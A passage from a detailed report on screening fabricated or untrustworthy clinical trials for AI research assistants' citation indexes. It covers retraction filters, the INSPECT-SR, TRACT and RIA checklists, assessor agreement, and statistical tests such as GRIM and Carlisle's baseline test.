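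A developer could extend the filter by checking the reference list of every review in the index. This would take little work, but it would produce false alarms, because some reviews cite a retracted trial only to explain why they excluded it. Xu and colleagues needed people to read the full texts to find out which trials had been pooled. For reviews, a warning that identifies the retracted trial therefore makes more sense than automatic exclusion.

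### What a perfect filter would let through

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant cites a fabricated trial at a steady rate for ten years, and the journal retracts the trial after three. A filter that detects the retraction on the day it appears still lets through the first three years of citations, or 30% of the total.

Now suppose that journals ever retract only one in five such trials. The filter lets through 30% of the citations to that fifth and all the citations to the rest:

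0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 100% = 86%.

More generally, if journals retract a share r of fabricated trials after d years, and the assistant cites each trial for T years, the share of citations that gets through is 1 − r(1 − d/T). With T fixed at ten years, the illustrative results are:

| Share of fabricated trials ever retracted | Retracted after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
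| All | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Half | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| One in five | 82% | 86% | 90% |

When journals retract so few trials, faster decisions alone achieve little. If journals retract a fifth of trials, cutting the delay from three years to one lowers the share of citations that get through from 86% to 82%. Retracting half, with the delay still at three years, lowers it to 65%. A fifth is close to the rate in Mol's set, where journals had retracted 21% of flagged trials. At the 14% rate from the 172 trials and a three-year delay, about 90% of citations would get through.

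Assuming a steady citation rate probably overstates how much the filter catches. Several assistants favour recent papers, so they may cite a trial most often in the years before anyone has questioned it. If half of all citations came in the first three years, the filter would let through 50% of them even if journals retracted every fabricated trial, and 90% if they retracted one in five. The filter also cannot correct an answer that a clinician has already acted on.

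Despite these limits, the filter is well worth having. It costs almost nothing to run, and it should rarely flag a paper that hasn't been retracted, provided the software reads the type of notice correctly. Some of the papers it removes will describe real research, but losing them does little harm. Corrected republications, such as the PREDIMED reanalysis, should stay in the index.

However well it is built, a retraction filter can catch only the papers that journals have acted on. In *Systematic Reviews and Corrections and Retractions*, Wilkinson uses the 172 trials to argue that reviewers can't rely on retraction status alone, and notes that reviewers may be the first to notice a problem. A person or program has to examine the trial itself to catch a fabrication before the journal acts.

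## Studies of trustworthiness checklists used by systematic reviewers

Reviewers use trustworthiness checklists to examine trials. They can answer most of the questions from the published report and records such as the trial's registration, without the investigators' dataset, so a developer could in principle apply a checklist to any trial in an assistant's index.

### INSPECT-SR

INSPECT-SR, short for "Investigating Problematic Clinical Trials in Systematic Reviews", came out of a five-stage project with experts from many countries. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, set out its 21 checks in four domains:

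| Domain | Checks | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Post-publication notices | 3 | A retraction; an expression of concern or similar notice; notices on the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Problems with ethical approval; late or missing registration; mismatches between paper and registration; implausible recruitment; methods that the reported resources could not support |
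| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text or tables, or text that does not fit the study; manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results | 11 | Participants who do not meet the entry criteria; implausible group sizes, baseline data, dropout or outcomes; inconsistent participant numbers; conflicts between text, tables and figures; impossible averages; statistical errors; other contradictions; conflicts between papers on the same trial |

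The assessor answers each check with yes, no, unclear or not applicable, and a "yes" always means a possible problem. After each domain, the assessor records no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, without a scoring rule. A retraction is usually enough for serious concerns, but most other problems call for judgement. The overall verdict should be at least as severe as the worst domain, and some concerns in several domains can add up to serious concerns overall. An assessor who reaches serious concerns at any point can stop, so the quick and decisive checks come first.

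Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two reviewers, preferably including someone who knows the subject, assess every eligible trial independently and ask the investigators about anything unclear. They advise excluding trials with serious concerns, and running the meta-analysis with and without those that raise some concerns. An assistant that cites single papers has no pooled result to recalculate, so it could only rank such a trial lower or add a warning.

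Assessors using the tool can seldom rule out an honest mistake, so it is not a test for fraud. A clinician should avoid relying on the study's result in either case, but an assistant's warning could fairly cite "serious concerns about the data" without calling the study "fabricated", which would claim more than the assessor knows.

Cochrane helped develop INSPECT-SR and intended to recommend it after testing, according to Cochrane's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity*. When the tool came out in 2025, Cochrane announced in *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* that the tool was under consideration for formal endorsement, with details expected before the end of the year. Cochrane's *INSPECT-SR* (2026) describes a training session for review authors and editors that March and free online workshops. Cochrane encourages review authors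 to use such a tool but does not require INSPECT-SR.

### An invented trial, check by check

Suppose that an article from 2022 reports that a new tablet halves attacks of cluster headache, an uncommon and very painful condition. The article, invented for this example, describes 80 adults whom one small clinic recruited between January and March 2021 and divided into two groups of 40. An assessor might record the following:

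| Check | Finding | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction or expression of concern | No notice in any database | No |
| The team's other studies | Journals have retracted two of the senior author's earlier trials | Yes |
| Timing of registration | The investigators registered the trial in June 2021, after recruitment ended | Yes |
| Paper against registration | 60 participants in the registry, 80 in the paper | Yes |
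| Recruitment | A small clinic found 80 people with an uncommon condition in three months | Yes |
| Entry criteria | The age limit was 60, but the oldest participant was 67 | Yes |
| Group sizes | Exactly 40 in each group | No |
| Averages of whole numbers | 40 people had a mean of 3.16 attacks in the past week | Yes |

Tossing a coin for each of 80 people would produce a 40–40 split about 9% of the time, and many trials use methods that keep the groups equal, so the equal groups give little reason for suspicion. The average is a more serious problem. Each person has a whole number of attacks, so the total must also be a whole number. Among 40 people, 126 attacks give a mean of 3.15 and 127 give 3.175, so a mean of 3.16 is impossible.

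Even this has a possible innocent explanation. If two people left the question blank, 120 attacks among the other 38 would give a mean of 3.16. The age of 67 could be a typing error. The assessor would ask the investigators about both and might never hear back. One careful assessor could then record some concerns in three domains and give an overall verdict of "some concerns", while another could decide that the problems together are serious. INSPECT-SR allows both verdicts and gives no fixed rule for choosing between them, which an automated screen would need.

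Real cases can be much clearer. Wilkinson applied a draft of the tool to a retracted trial whose senior author had more than 50 notices in the Retraction Watch database. The paper and its registration gave different recruitment dates and different descriptions of the control treatment. Some of the average Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's condition in whole numbers, were impossible. Several results were almost identical to those of another trial by the same group.

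### The development study

The INSPECT-SR team drew 116 possible checks from the literature, a qualitative study of experts and a survey. It set aside 40 that needed individual participant data and four that were impractical. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, the team tested the remaining 72 on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews.

The assessors knew how to appraise trials but did not need experience investigating misconduct, since most future users would have none. They had little or no familiarity with the topics of 23 of the 50 reviews. For each trial, an assessor marked every check as passed, failed, possibly failed or not feasible, and then recorded any concerns about the trial's authenticity. A second assessor checked the work.

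The assessors had no concerns about 60 trials, some concerns about 24 (25%) and serious concerns about 6 (6%). Only two of the 30 trials that raised concerns had a retraction or expression of concern, so checking for these notices would have missed the other 28. However, nobody had confirmed the assessors' suspicions, and some probably came from misapplied checks. For example, an assessor who recalculates a p-value from rounded averages can get a different answer from investigators who used the full data. The assessors' test for comparing the spread of values between groups also flags too many trials when the data are skewed.

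The full list took more than three hours for 40 trials (42%) and between 90 minutes and three hours for another 29.

When the team removed every trial with some or serious concerns, 11 of the 50 meta-analyses (22%) had no trials left. The sample exaggerates this effect, because the team chose only meta-analyses with five trials or fewer, and 54% had just one. None of the meta-analyses that kept at least one trial changed in statistical significance. Still, an assistant's answer may also depend on a few papers, so a strict screen could leave the assistant with nothing to cite on some questions.

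Concerns about authenticity showed no relationship with risk of bias, except for bias related to allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who recruit participants from knowing which treatment comes next. Assessors doubted the authenticity of trials with a low or unclear risk of this bias more often than that of trials with a high risk (p = 0.01). This could be a chance finding among several comparisons, but it would also be expected if people who invent trials take care to describe sound methods.

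### Why no single check can serve as a filter

Many of the checks that would be easiest to automate failed for a large share of the trials:

| Problem | Trials that failed or possibly failed |
|---|---|
| Data not publicly available | 81% |
| No statement of what each author contributed | 69% |
| Incomplete statement of contributions | 57% |
| Not registered before the trial began | 56% |
| No funding source reported | 40% |
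| Implausible differences in spread between groups at baseline | 28% |
| Incorrect results of statistical tests on outcomes | 21% |

If an assistant rejected every trial that investigators had not registered in advance, it would reject about 53 of the 95 trials. The assessors had concerns about only 30, so at least 23 of the rejected trials would be ones that had raised no concerns. If the assistant instead required public data, it would reject about 77 trials, including at least 47 that had raised no concerns.

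A registration rule could also miss many fabricated trials, because investigators had registered nearly all of the worst trials that Bramley and colleagues found. Registration may be a more useful sign in some fields or periods than in others, and a fabricator can easily learn to register on time.

Trials that worried the assessors overall failed 11 of the 72 checks more often than other trials did. These included checks for implausible baseline data, implausible outcomes, contradictions between text and tables, implausibly fast recruitment, and late or missing registration. But the same people answered the checks and gave the overall verdict, so these associations show what influenced the assessors, not which checks best identify fabricated trials.

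Assessors usually could not carry out some potentially powerful checks. Comparing dropout across all of an author's trials was not feasible for 84% of trials, and looking for unnatural digit patterns across an author's papers was not feasible for 90%. Withdrawal patterns were one of the clues in the case of the 172 trials from one research group. A developer with a large index could gather an author's papers much faster than a reviewer can, so software might make these checks practical.

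### From 72 checks to 21

After the development study, the team asked experts and likely users to rate a refined list of 69 checks in two rounds, with 148 participants in the first and 134 in the second. The team kept a check if at least 80% of second-round participants rated its usefulness at 7 or more out of 9. Twenty-nine checks met this threshold, and 21 remained after a series of meetings. The final selection therefore rests more on expert opinion than on measurements of how well the checks work.

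Forty people then tested the draft on real trials. Assessing a trial took a median of 45 minutes, and the middle half of the times ran from 27 to 74 minutes. Some assessments were short because the assessor found a decisive problem early and stopped. Thirty-seven of the testers thought their own judgements were reasonable, which suggests they were confident but doesn't show that the judgements were accurate.

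If each assessment takes 45 minutes, one person working 1,600 hours a year could assess about 2,100 trials. Using the recommended second reviewer would halve the number of trials assessed per person. This workload is manageable for a systematic review, but people could assess only a small selection of the trials in an assistant's index, perhaps those the assistant cites most often.

### TRACT and other checklists

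The TRACT checklist by Mol and colleagues has 19 items in seven domains: governance, the author group, plausibility of the intervention, timeframe, dropout, baseline characteristics and outcomes. Assessors rate each item as no concerns, some concerns or major concerns, and consider a fuller investigation if most items raise major concerns.

The two tools check many of the same things, but TRACT puts more weight on who wrote the paper. It counts against a trial if there are three or fewer authors, or if the first author publishes more than about three trials a year. TRACT also treats a gap of more than 15% between the planned and actual number of participants as a major concern. The INSPECT-SR guidance cautions against penalising trials for recruiting too few people, which can easily happen to honest investigators.

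Mol and colleagues had not validated TRACT when they published it and set no score for failure, so reviewers have chosen their own. In their review *Balloon catheter plus concurrent vaginal misoprostol versus vaginal misoprostol alone*, Patabendige, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a score of 10 or more as one of several grounds for failing a trial. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* set the pass mark at 8 or less and called it "arbitrary". A score of 9 would fail a trial under the second threshold but not the first. *Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage* sorted trials into low, moderate and high risk and failed those at moderate or high risk.

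Other checklists depend on the investigators' cooperation. *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews* describes the screening tool used to exclude a quarter of 374 pregnancy and childbirth trials. One person applied it to all the trials, consulting a colleague when the decision was not obvious. The tool includes questions about whether the investigators replied on time and whether they supplied the protocol or ethics letter and the raw data, so a failure to reply can count against a trial. An assistant that needs to answer within seconds cannot email investigators and wait for a reply.

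### Agreement between assessors

When two trained people disagree about a trial, software that copies one of them will disagree with the other. In the TRACT pilot, groups of three or four people assessed the same articles and agreed on 65% of their yes-or-no answers. Two people answering at random would agree on about 50%. Assessors agreed least on whether a trial's effect was much larger than in similar trials, largely because some of them did not know the field.

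Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used their own checklist, RIA, to measure agreement between two assessors on a larger scale. The checklist covers retraction, registration, ethics approval, authorship, and the plausibility of the methods and results. One assessor was a beginner with at most a year's experience of evidence synthesis, and the other was more experienced. They rated each of 206 trials of COVID-19 treatments as pass, fail or awaiting more information.

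The two assessors gave the same overall rating to 143 of the 206 trials (69%). Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the team also calculated kappa. In its basic form,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Weibel and colleagues used a version that also counts near misses as partial agreement, such as when one person chooses "awaiting information" and another chooses "fail". Their kappa was 0.5, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement.

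Agreement depended heavily on the question. The assessors disagreed about retraction in 5% of trials, registration in 37%, ethics approval in 39% and the plausibility of results in about 49%. The registration figure is surprising because that check mostly involves comparing dates in a public registry. Software could apply one rule to those dates consistently, though someone would still have to decide how to treat delays at the registry. Plausibility is harder to automate because experts have no agreed answer for software to copy.

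The disagreements were so common that the team added an unplanned step. A senior assessor re-examined every trial on retraction, registration and ethics, and reviewed the disputed judgements on the other questions. The initial assessment took 21 to 27 minutes per trial. The team said this extra work took much longer, but did not systematically record the time. It also sent 165 queries to trial authors and received 35 responses.

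These results may understate how well two experts would agree, because one assessor in each pair was a beginner. Wilkinson and colleagues did not measure agreement when users tested INSPECT-SR. INSPECT-SR has no fixed rule for turning answers into verdicts, so its users might agree no more often than users of RIA.

### Accuracy against retracted trials

One of the few tests of accuracy predates these checklists. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (2015), Cole, Nowbar and colleagues randomly selected 50 retracted trial reports and matched each with the preceding unretracted trial report from the same journal. After they removed all signs of retraction, three scientists read all 100 reports for statements that contradicted each other or were mathematically impossible, such as subgroups of five, five and six patients in a total of 15.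 A discrepancy counted only if the three readers and a senior colleague all accepted it.

| Sign of trouble | Retracted reports flagged | Unretracted reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one discrepancy | 84% | 48% |
| Three or more discrepancies | 70% | 34% |

With a threshold of three, the readers had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 66%. This is better than guessing, but a filter with that specificity would reject a third of the unretracted trials. Cole and colleagues advised against using any threshold to dismiss a trial and suggested requesting the raw data when there are discrepancies.

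The readers needed no specialist knowledge, and many of these contradictions would also lead to a "yes" in the results domain of INSPECT-SR. The test provides little information about the other domains. Journals had retracted 23 of the 50 reports for misconduct and most of the others for honest errors, plagiarism or duplicate publication. The readers found at least one discrepancy in 19 of the 23 misconduct cases (83%), about the same share as among all the retracted reports. Even this figure does not measure sensitivity for fabricated trials, because misconduct does not always involve invented data.

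A single reader would have found far fewer of the 479 discrepancies, since 62% were spotted by only one of the three scientists and 14% were spotted independently by all three. Each scientist spent a median of 23 minutes on a report. Software can run the same arithmetic checks on every number, which makes this kind of work a good candidate for automation.

### The missing reference standard

Researchers can seldom measure a checklist's sensitivity, because they rarely know which trials are fabricated. A confession or a full investigation can settle a case, but most suspect trials have neither, and the trialists often do not share data that could reveal fabrication. The papers that introduced INSPECT-SR and TRACT do not report a sensitivity for either tool.

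Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retraction, the obvious substitute, as an objective standard, because journals' decisions to retract are subjective and partly arbitrary. To see what can go wrong, suppose that 10 of 100 trials are fabricated and that journals have retracted only two of those 10. A checklist flags eight of the fabricated trials, including both retracted ones, and nine of the 90 genuine trials.

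| Measure | Judged against the truth | Judged against retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% (8 of 10) | 100% (2 of 2) |
| Specificity | 90% (81 of 90) | 85% (83 of 98) |
| Positive predictive value | 47% (8 of 17) | 12% (2 of 17) |

When judged against retractions, the checklist appears to catch every fabricated trial, although it missed two. Its flags also appear much less trustworthy than they are, because six correct flags count as false alarms. In practice, sensitivity is also likely to look too high, because journals tend to retract trials whose faults someone was able to find, so skilful fabrications are less likely to be in the test set. Researchers must also hide the retraction notices, as Cole and colleagues did, because INSPECT-SR assessors check for a retraction first.

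Raw data give a better standard when they are available. Patabendige and colleagues spent more than a year seeking data from 22 labour-induction trials and received eight datasets. They excluded three of these trials. Two of the datasets contained many duplicated rows, and the third showed no evidence of randomisation and had several pairs of identical records. The trial investigators did not explain the problems.

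Only two of the five trials that passed the data checks had been registered in advance. Two were registered late and one was never registered, so a strict registration filter would have rejected three trials that the team found no reason to exclude. Passing the data checks does not prove that a dataset is genuine, but the data themselves are more direct evidence than the registration date.

The same review cannot show how well TRACT predicts bad data. Thirteen of the 22 trials failed the team's trustworthiness criteria, but those criteria included registration and whether the data were available for checking. Ten of the 14 trials without shared data failed, compared with three of the eight with shared data. The team could not confirm that the data from those ten were bad. A fairer test would have one group rate the published papers without seeing the data and another examine the datasets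 without seeing the ratings.

Even a fair test would cover only investigators who share their data, and fabricators have a reason to refuse. A checklist that relies on the report alone probably misses many fabricated trials. Carlisle found far more flawed trials when he had participant data, and his choice of datasets probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Researchers could also test the checklists on trial reports they had invented, mixed with reports of well-documented trials. The measured sensitivity would apply only to fabrications as skilful as theirs, and it could fall over time as fabricators learn to pass the checklists, which are both public. Mol and colleagues acknowledge that a fabricator could write a paper to satisfy every TRACT item. Wilkinson and colleagues expect INSPECT-SR to expose and deter more fake trials than it helps to create, but call for research on whether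 people or language models can evade it.

### What each check needs

For an assistant, the choice of checks depends largely on what its software can read. The 21 INSPECT-SR checks can be grouped by the main material they require:

| Material | Checks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| DOI or PubMed number | Retraction; expression of concern or similar notice | 2 |
| Authors' names and a retraction database | Notices on the team's other studies | 1 |
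| Paper and trial registry | Timing of registration; mismatches with the registration | 2 |
| Full text | Ethical approval; entry criteria; group sizes; conflicts between text, tables and figures; participant numbers; impossible averages; statistical errors; other contradictions | 8 |
| Full text and knowledge of the subject | Plausibility of recruitment, methods, baseline data, dropout and outcomes | 5 |
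| Full text and other papers | Copied text or tables; duplicated figures; conflicts between papers on the same trial | 3 |

An assistant that has only titles, abstracts and publication details can therefore complete just the first three checks, which all concern notices that journals have already published. The third needs care because authors can share a name, some retractions follow honest errors, and a warning based on a colleague's record could harm an innocent researcher.

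Software can partly carry out a few more checks using the abstract. If the abstract gives a registration number, software can look up when the investigators registered the trial. If it gives group sizes and results, software can test whether the percentages and p-values are possible. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a trial whose abstract appears to contain statistical anomalies. The trial tested the Fetal Pillow, an inflatable device for difficult caesarean births. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reversed a recommendation on the device after the journal retracted the trial. An early check of the abstract might have prompted someone to read the full report more closely.

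However, most of the useful evidence is in the tables. In the invented headache trial, the participant's age and the impossible average would probably not appear in the abstract. Assistants that see only the abstracts of paywalled papers would need publishers' permission to read more. TRACT assessors also need the full text, along with the trial registration, so they have little to assess when a trial has no published report. For one unpublished trial in their review, Patabendige and colleagues could check only the data and other records.

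### Studies that the checklists do not cover

INSPECT-SR, TRACT and RIA apply only to randomised trials, and RIA is further limited to trials of medicines. Assistants also cite observational studies, laboratory research, reviews and guidelines. The *Cureus* paper that cited bixonimania was not a randomised trial, so none of the three checklists covers it.

Wilkinson and colleagues plan versions of their checklist for non-randomised studies and for journal editors, and are developing another for trials with individual participant data. Until the version for non-randomised studies is available, a developer could apply some of the existing checks to observational studies. Copied text, impossible averages and missing ethical approval are warning signs in any study of patients. Checks that depend on random allocation would not work, because groups in an observational study can differ for reasons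 other than fabrication. Late or missing registration would also be weak evidence of fabrication, since many honest researchers never register observational studies.

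## Statistical tests for invented data, and whether AI-made data pass them

Several checks in INSPECT-SR's results domain are simple calculations that software could run on every trial in an assistant's index. Tests on published figures work best when a fabricator has typed averages and percentages straight into a table with no dataset behind them, because people find it hard to make up averages that fit together. If the fabricator instead invented a row of data for every patient and calculated the table from those rows, the table will be arithmetically consistent, and detecting the fabrication usually requires the rows themselves.

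### Averages that cannot exist

The GRIM test, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, shows that the 40 people in the invented headache trial could not have had a mean of 3.16 attacks. Nick Brown, who later found the copied records in the ivermectin dataset, devised the test with James Heathers. Brown and Heathers (2016) state in *The GRIM test* that when every score is a whole number, the reported mean multiplied by the number of people must come very close to a whole number.

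In one example, 28 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reported a mean of 5.19. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32. A total of 145 would give a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 would give 5.21, so no set of answers produces 5.19.

Rounding decides how close is close enough. For a mean M of N scores, printed to two decimals, the total must lie between

(M − 0.005) × N and (M + 0.005) × N.

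Here the range runs from 145.18 to 145.46 and contains no whole number. The range's width is 0.01 times the sample size, so the test weakens as the sample grows. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a mean typed at random has a 72% chance of failing. With 75 people, the chance is 25%. With 100 or more people, the range always contains a whole number and every mean passes. When a paper prints means to one decimal, the test stops working at ten or more people.

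Percentages are better to test in medical trials, which report deaths, side effects and many patient characteristics this way. A percentage given to one decimal place is a proportion given to three, so software can test it in groups of up to 1,000 people. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 participants, which is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

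The GRIM test does not work for continuous measures such as weight or blood-test results, because their totals need not be whole numbers. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes how critics have misapplied it. Age is a common source of mistakes, because some investigators record completed years and others calculate decimals from the date of birth. Scores that average several questions also cause mistakes. In a dispute over experiments on body odour, a critic treated each outcome as one whole-number rating per person. The experimenters replied that each outcome combined two or three ratings, which made some of the "impossible" means possible.

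Whether a mean passes the test can depend on the rounding rule. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group, reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 for a whole-number score. Totals of 227 and 231 would give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which ordinarily round to 5.68 and 5.78, so the 2026 commentary counts both means as borderline failures. Brown and Heathers allowed exact halves to round either way, so both means pass under their rule. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values.

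Failures are common in ordinary research. Brown and Heathers searched 260 psychology articles and found 71 that they could test. Thirty-six of these had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They requested 21 datasets, received nine, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each. Two of the nine articles needed extensive corrections. If the score and the sample size are right, a failed test is therefore strong evidence of an error in the paper, but weak evidence that anyone invented the data. An assistant that rejected every paper with a failure would have excluded about half of the testable articles in that sample.

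*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended the idea to standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their mean. If the scores are whole numbers, their squares also add up to a whole number. Suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.20 for ten people. The scores total 35, and their squares would have to add up to between 135.35 and 135.57, which is impossible because there is no whole number in that range. A sum of 135 would give a standard deviation of 1.18, and 136 would give 1.22.

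Both tests can detect fabrication only if someone made up a summary statistic instead of calculating it. If a fabricator invents 40 whole-number scores and averages them in a spreadsheet, the mean passes.

### Groups that are too alike

John Carlisle's baseline test checks for a different mistake. In a randomised trial, the groups should differ only by chance before treatment starts. For each baseline variable, such as age or weight, an analyst can calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one reported. If allocation was random and the variable is continuous and well behaved, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About 5% of these p-values should therefore be above 0.95, where the groups are almost identical, and about 5% below 0.05, where they are very different.

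Fabricators tend to make the groups too similar, because a balanced table reassures peer reviewers. Some go the other way and create differences that chance would hardly ever produce. One close match is no evidence of anything, so Carlisle combines the variables. He converts each p-value into a z-score, its position on the standard bell curve, and combines k of them with Stouffer's method:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k.

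Suppose a trial reports ten variables, and each matches so closely that chance would produce a closer match only 5% of the time. Each variable then has a z-score of 1.645, and Z = 16.45/√10 = 5.2. If the variables are independent, chance would produce a Z that high about once in ten million trials.

Carlisle gives trials some benefit of the doubt. According to Klang and Olsson, he calculates each p-value in two or three ways and keeps the one nearest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious. In 2012 he used an early version of the test on the trials of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, and the investigation that followed led journals to retract more than 170 papers. In 2016 *Anaesthesia* decided to apply the test to every trial it received.

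The best-known application is Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). It covers 5,087 trials that six anaesthetic journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2000 and 2015. Carlisle analysed 72,261 means of 29,789 baseline variables. Journals had already retracted 72 of the trials, which allows a rough test of accuracy:

| Combined p-value | Retracted trials flagged (of 72) | Unretracted trials flagged (of 5,015) |
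|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of 0 or 1 (10% expected by chance) | 31 (43%) | 763 (15.2%) |
| Beyond 1 in 10,000 | 8 (11%) | 82 (1.6%) |

With retraction as a proxy for fabrication, the looser threshold has a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 85%. The stricter one has a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of only 11%. Even that 11% overstates the test's performance, because seven of the eight retracted trials it caught were by Fujii, whom the method had exposed five years earlier. The anaesthetic and general journals had similar distributions, so the excess of odd tables was not limited to anaesthesia.

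Carlisle got better results when he looked at authors. He listed every author with at least two trials beyond a threshold of 1 in 100. The list included three notorious authors with retracted trials, Fujii, Joachim Boldt and Scott Reuben, and 21 first or corresponding authors of 65 unretracted trials. Some of those 21 may have invented data, but Carlisle named unintentional error, correlated variables, stratified allocation and poor methods as other possible causes of their results.

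### The dispute over correlation

The most serious criticism is that these tests assume baseline variables are independent. Heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure, so if two groups match on weight by chance, their blood pressures will probably be closer too. Ten matches on related variables are therefore weaker evidence of fabrication than ten on unrelated ones.

Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, give the variance of Z as 1 + (k − 1)ρ, instead of 1, when every pair of z-scores has a correlation of ρ. In the ten-variable example, a correlation of 0.3 gives a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the corrected value of Z is 5.2/√3.7 = 2.7. A value that large would occur by chance about once in 290 trials, so the result still justifies another look at the data but no longer seems to prove invention.

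The 0.3 in this calculation is the correlation between z-scores, which is usually lower than the correlation between the variables. Carlisle's scores measure how close the groups are and ignore which group is higher. The correlation between such scores is at most the square of the correlation between the variables, so variables correlated at 0.3 give scores correlated at 0.09 or less. With 0.09, Z would be 3.9, a probability of about 1 in 18,000, so moderate correlation weakens the test considerably but doesn't make it useless.

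Proschan and Shaw's own calculations, for a related test that flags only groups that are too alike, lead to the same view. They set the test to flag 5% of honest trials when the variables are independent, then worked out how many it would flag if every pair were correlated:

| Correlation between variables | 5 variables | 10 variables | 25 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 7% | 11% |
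| 0.50 | 9% | 15% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 34% | 50% |

Proschan and Shaw recommend assuming a correlation higher than any real trial would have, and using the result only to decide whether to investigate. Assuming perfect correlation would be more cautious, but the test would then almost never flag anything.

Proschan and Shaw examined a trial by Fujii and colleagues, who reported giving 24 dogs one of three doses of a sedative. The first two groups had mean heart rates of 141 and 143, and identical means for four of the eight baseline measurements. Groups this similar would occur in about one in 100,000 trials if the measurements were independent, and in 14% of trials if they were perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 between all pairs, which Proschan and Shaw consider unrealistically high, they would occur in 0.55% of trials, which is still low enough to justify asking for the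 data.

*Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* (Betensky and Chiou, 2017) criticised a similar test that Mark Bolland and colleagues had used on 33 trials from one group. In those trials, 52% of the 513 baseline p-values were above 0.8, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Bolland's team calculated the probability of such a distribution as 5 × 10⁻⁸². Betensky and Chiou simulated 31 properly randomised trials of the same sizes 100,000 times, with 17 variables in each. The test should have wrongly rejected randomisation in 5% of runs, but it did so in 13% to 20% when the correlation between variables was 0.4, and in 30% to 45% when correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

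These results undermine the stated probability, but they concern a threshold of 1 in 20 and do not show that correlation alone could put half of the p-values above 0.8. Betensky and Chiou do not question the finding of fraud, since the lead researcher had admitted it.

Bolland and colleagues replied with their own simulations. According to Klang and Olsson, rounding distorted the distribution of p-values in these simulations, but skewed data and stratified allocation, in which investigators balance the groups on chosen characteristics, had little effect. Bolland's team also concluded that correlation did not matter. Both sides can be right about correlation, because correlated variables still give evenly spread p-values over a very large number of trials. But within one trial or a few dozen, the p-values move together, so a test that counts each as separate evidence overstates the strength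 of the evidence.

Bolland's team then replaced the theoretical distribution with one observed in practice, using baseline p-values from many authentic trials. Mol and colleagues used this reference to test 13 trials by the author whose iron-treatment papers shared dozens of values. The baseline tables differed from the reference (p = 0.0007). When they left out the trials whose tables resembled each other, the p-value rose to 0.02, so much of the statistical evidence came from papers that a simple comparison had already exposed.

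Other features of honest data can cause false alarms. Bland pointed out in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* (2013) that skewed data do not give evenly spread p-values, and that age is seldom normally distributed in samples of people. Barnett measured how often such false alarms occur in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* (2023), using 500 simulated trials per scenario. A standard test of the p-values rejected 44% of sound tables with skewed variables, such as length of hospital stay, and 32% of sound tables from very small trials with yes-or-no variables.

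Barnett's own method compares the spread of the differences between groups with the spread expected by chance. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of sound tables in most scenarios, and 11% when the variables were strongly correlated. But it caught only 16% of tables in which he had copied half of one group's values into the other, while the standard test caught at least 95%. Neither method would be safe as an automatic filter, because the standard test raises too many false alarms and Barnett's misses most tables whose groups are too alike.

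In real trials, groups that differ too much are more common than groups that are too alike. Klang and Olsson classed 18.3% of their 568 trials as too different and 7.9% as too similar, where chance would give 5% of each. When they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between the scores, the share that was too similar fell to 3.3%, but 13.7% of the trials were still too different. Many of those have innocent explanations, such as standard errors mislabelled as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so in a group of 50 this mistake makes ordinary differences look about seven times too big. Klang and Olsson estimated that confusing the two could account for 23 of the 104 trials with groups that were too different and 9 of the 45 with groups that were too similar.

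If an assistant finds an odd baseline table in one paper, it has reason to examine the author's other trials, where evidence can accumulate, but not enough reason to hide the paper. A normal table is even less informative, because a fabricator who invents realistic rows of data can produce realistic differences between the groups.

### What the rows can reveal

Inventing a dataset requires getting far more details right than inventing a table, so analysts with the individual participant data can look for several kinds of mistake.

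Copied records are the most direct sign of invented data. Two patients may share an age and a weight, but they will rarely share a dozen measurements, and whole blocks of rows do not repeat by chance. The ivermectin dataset contained copied records.

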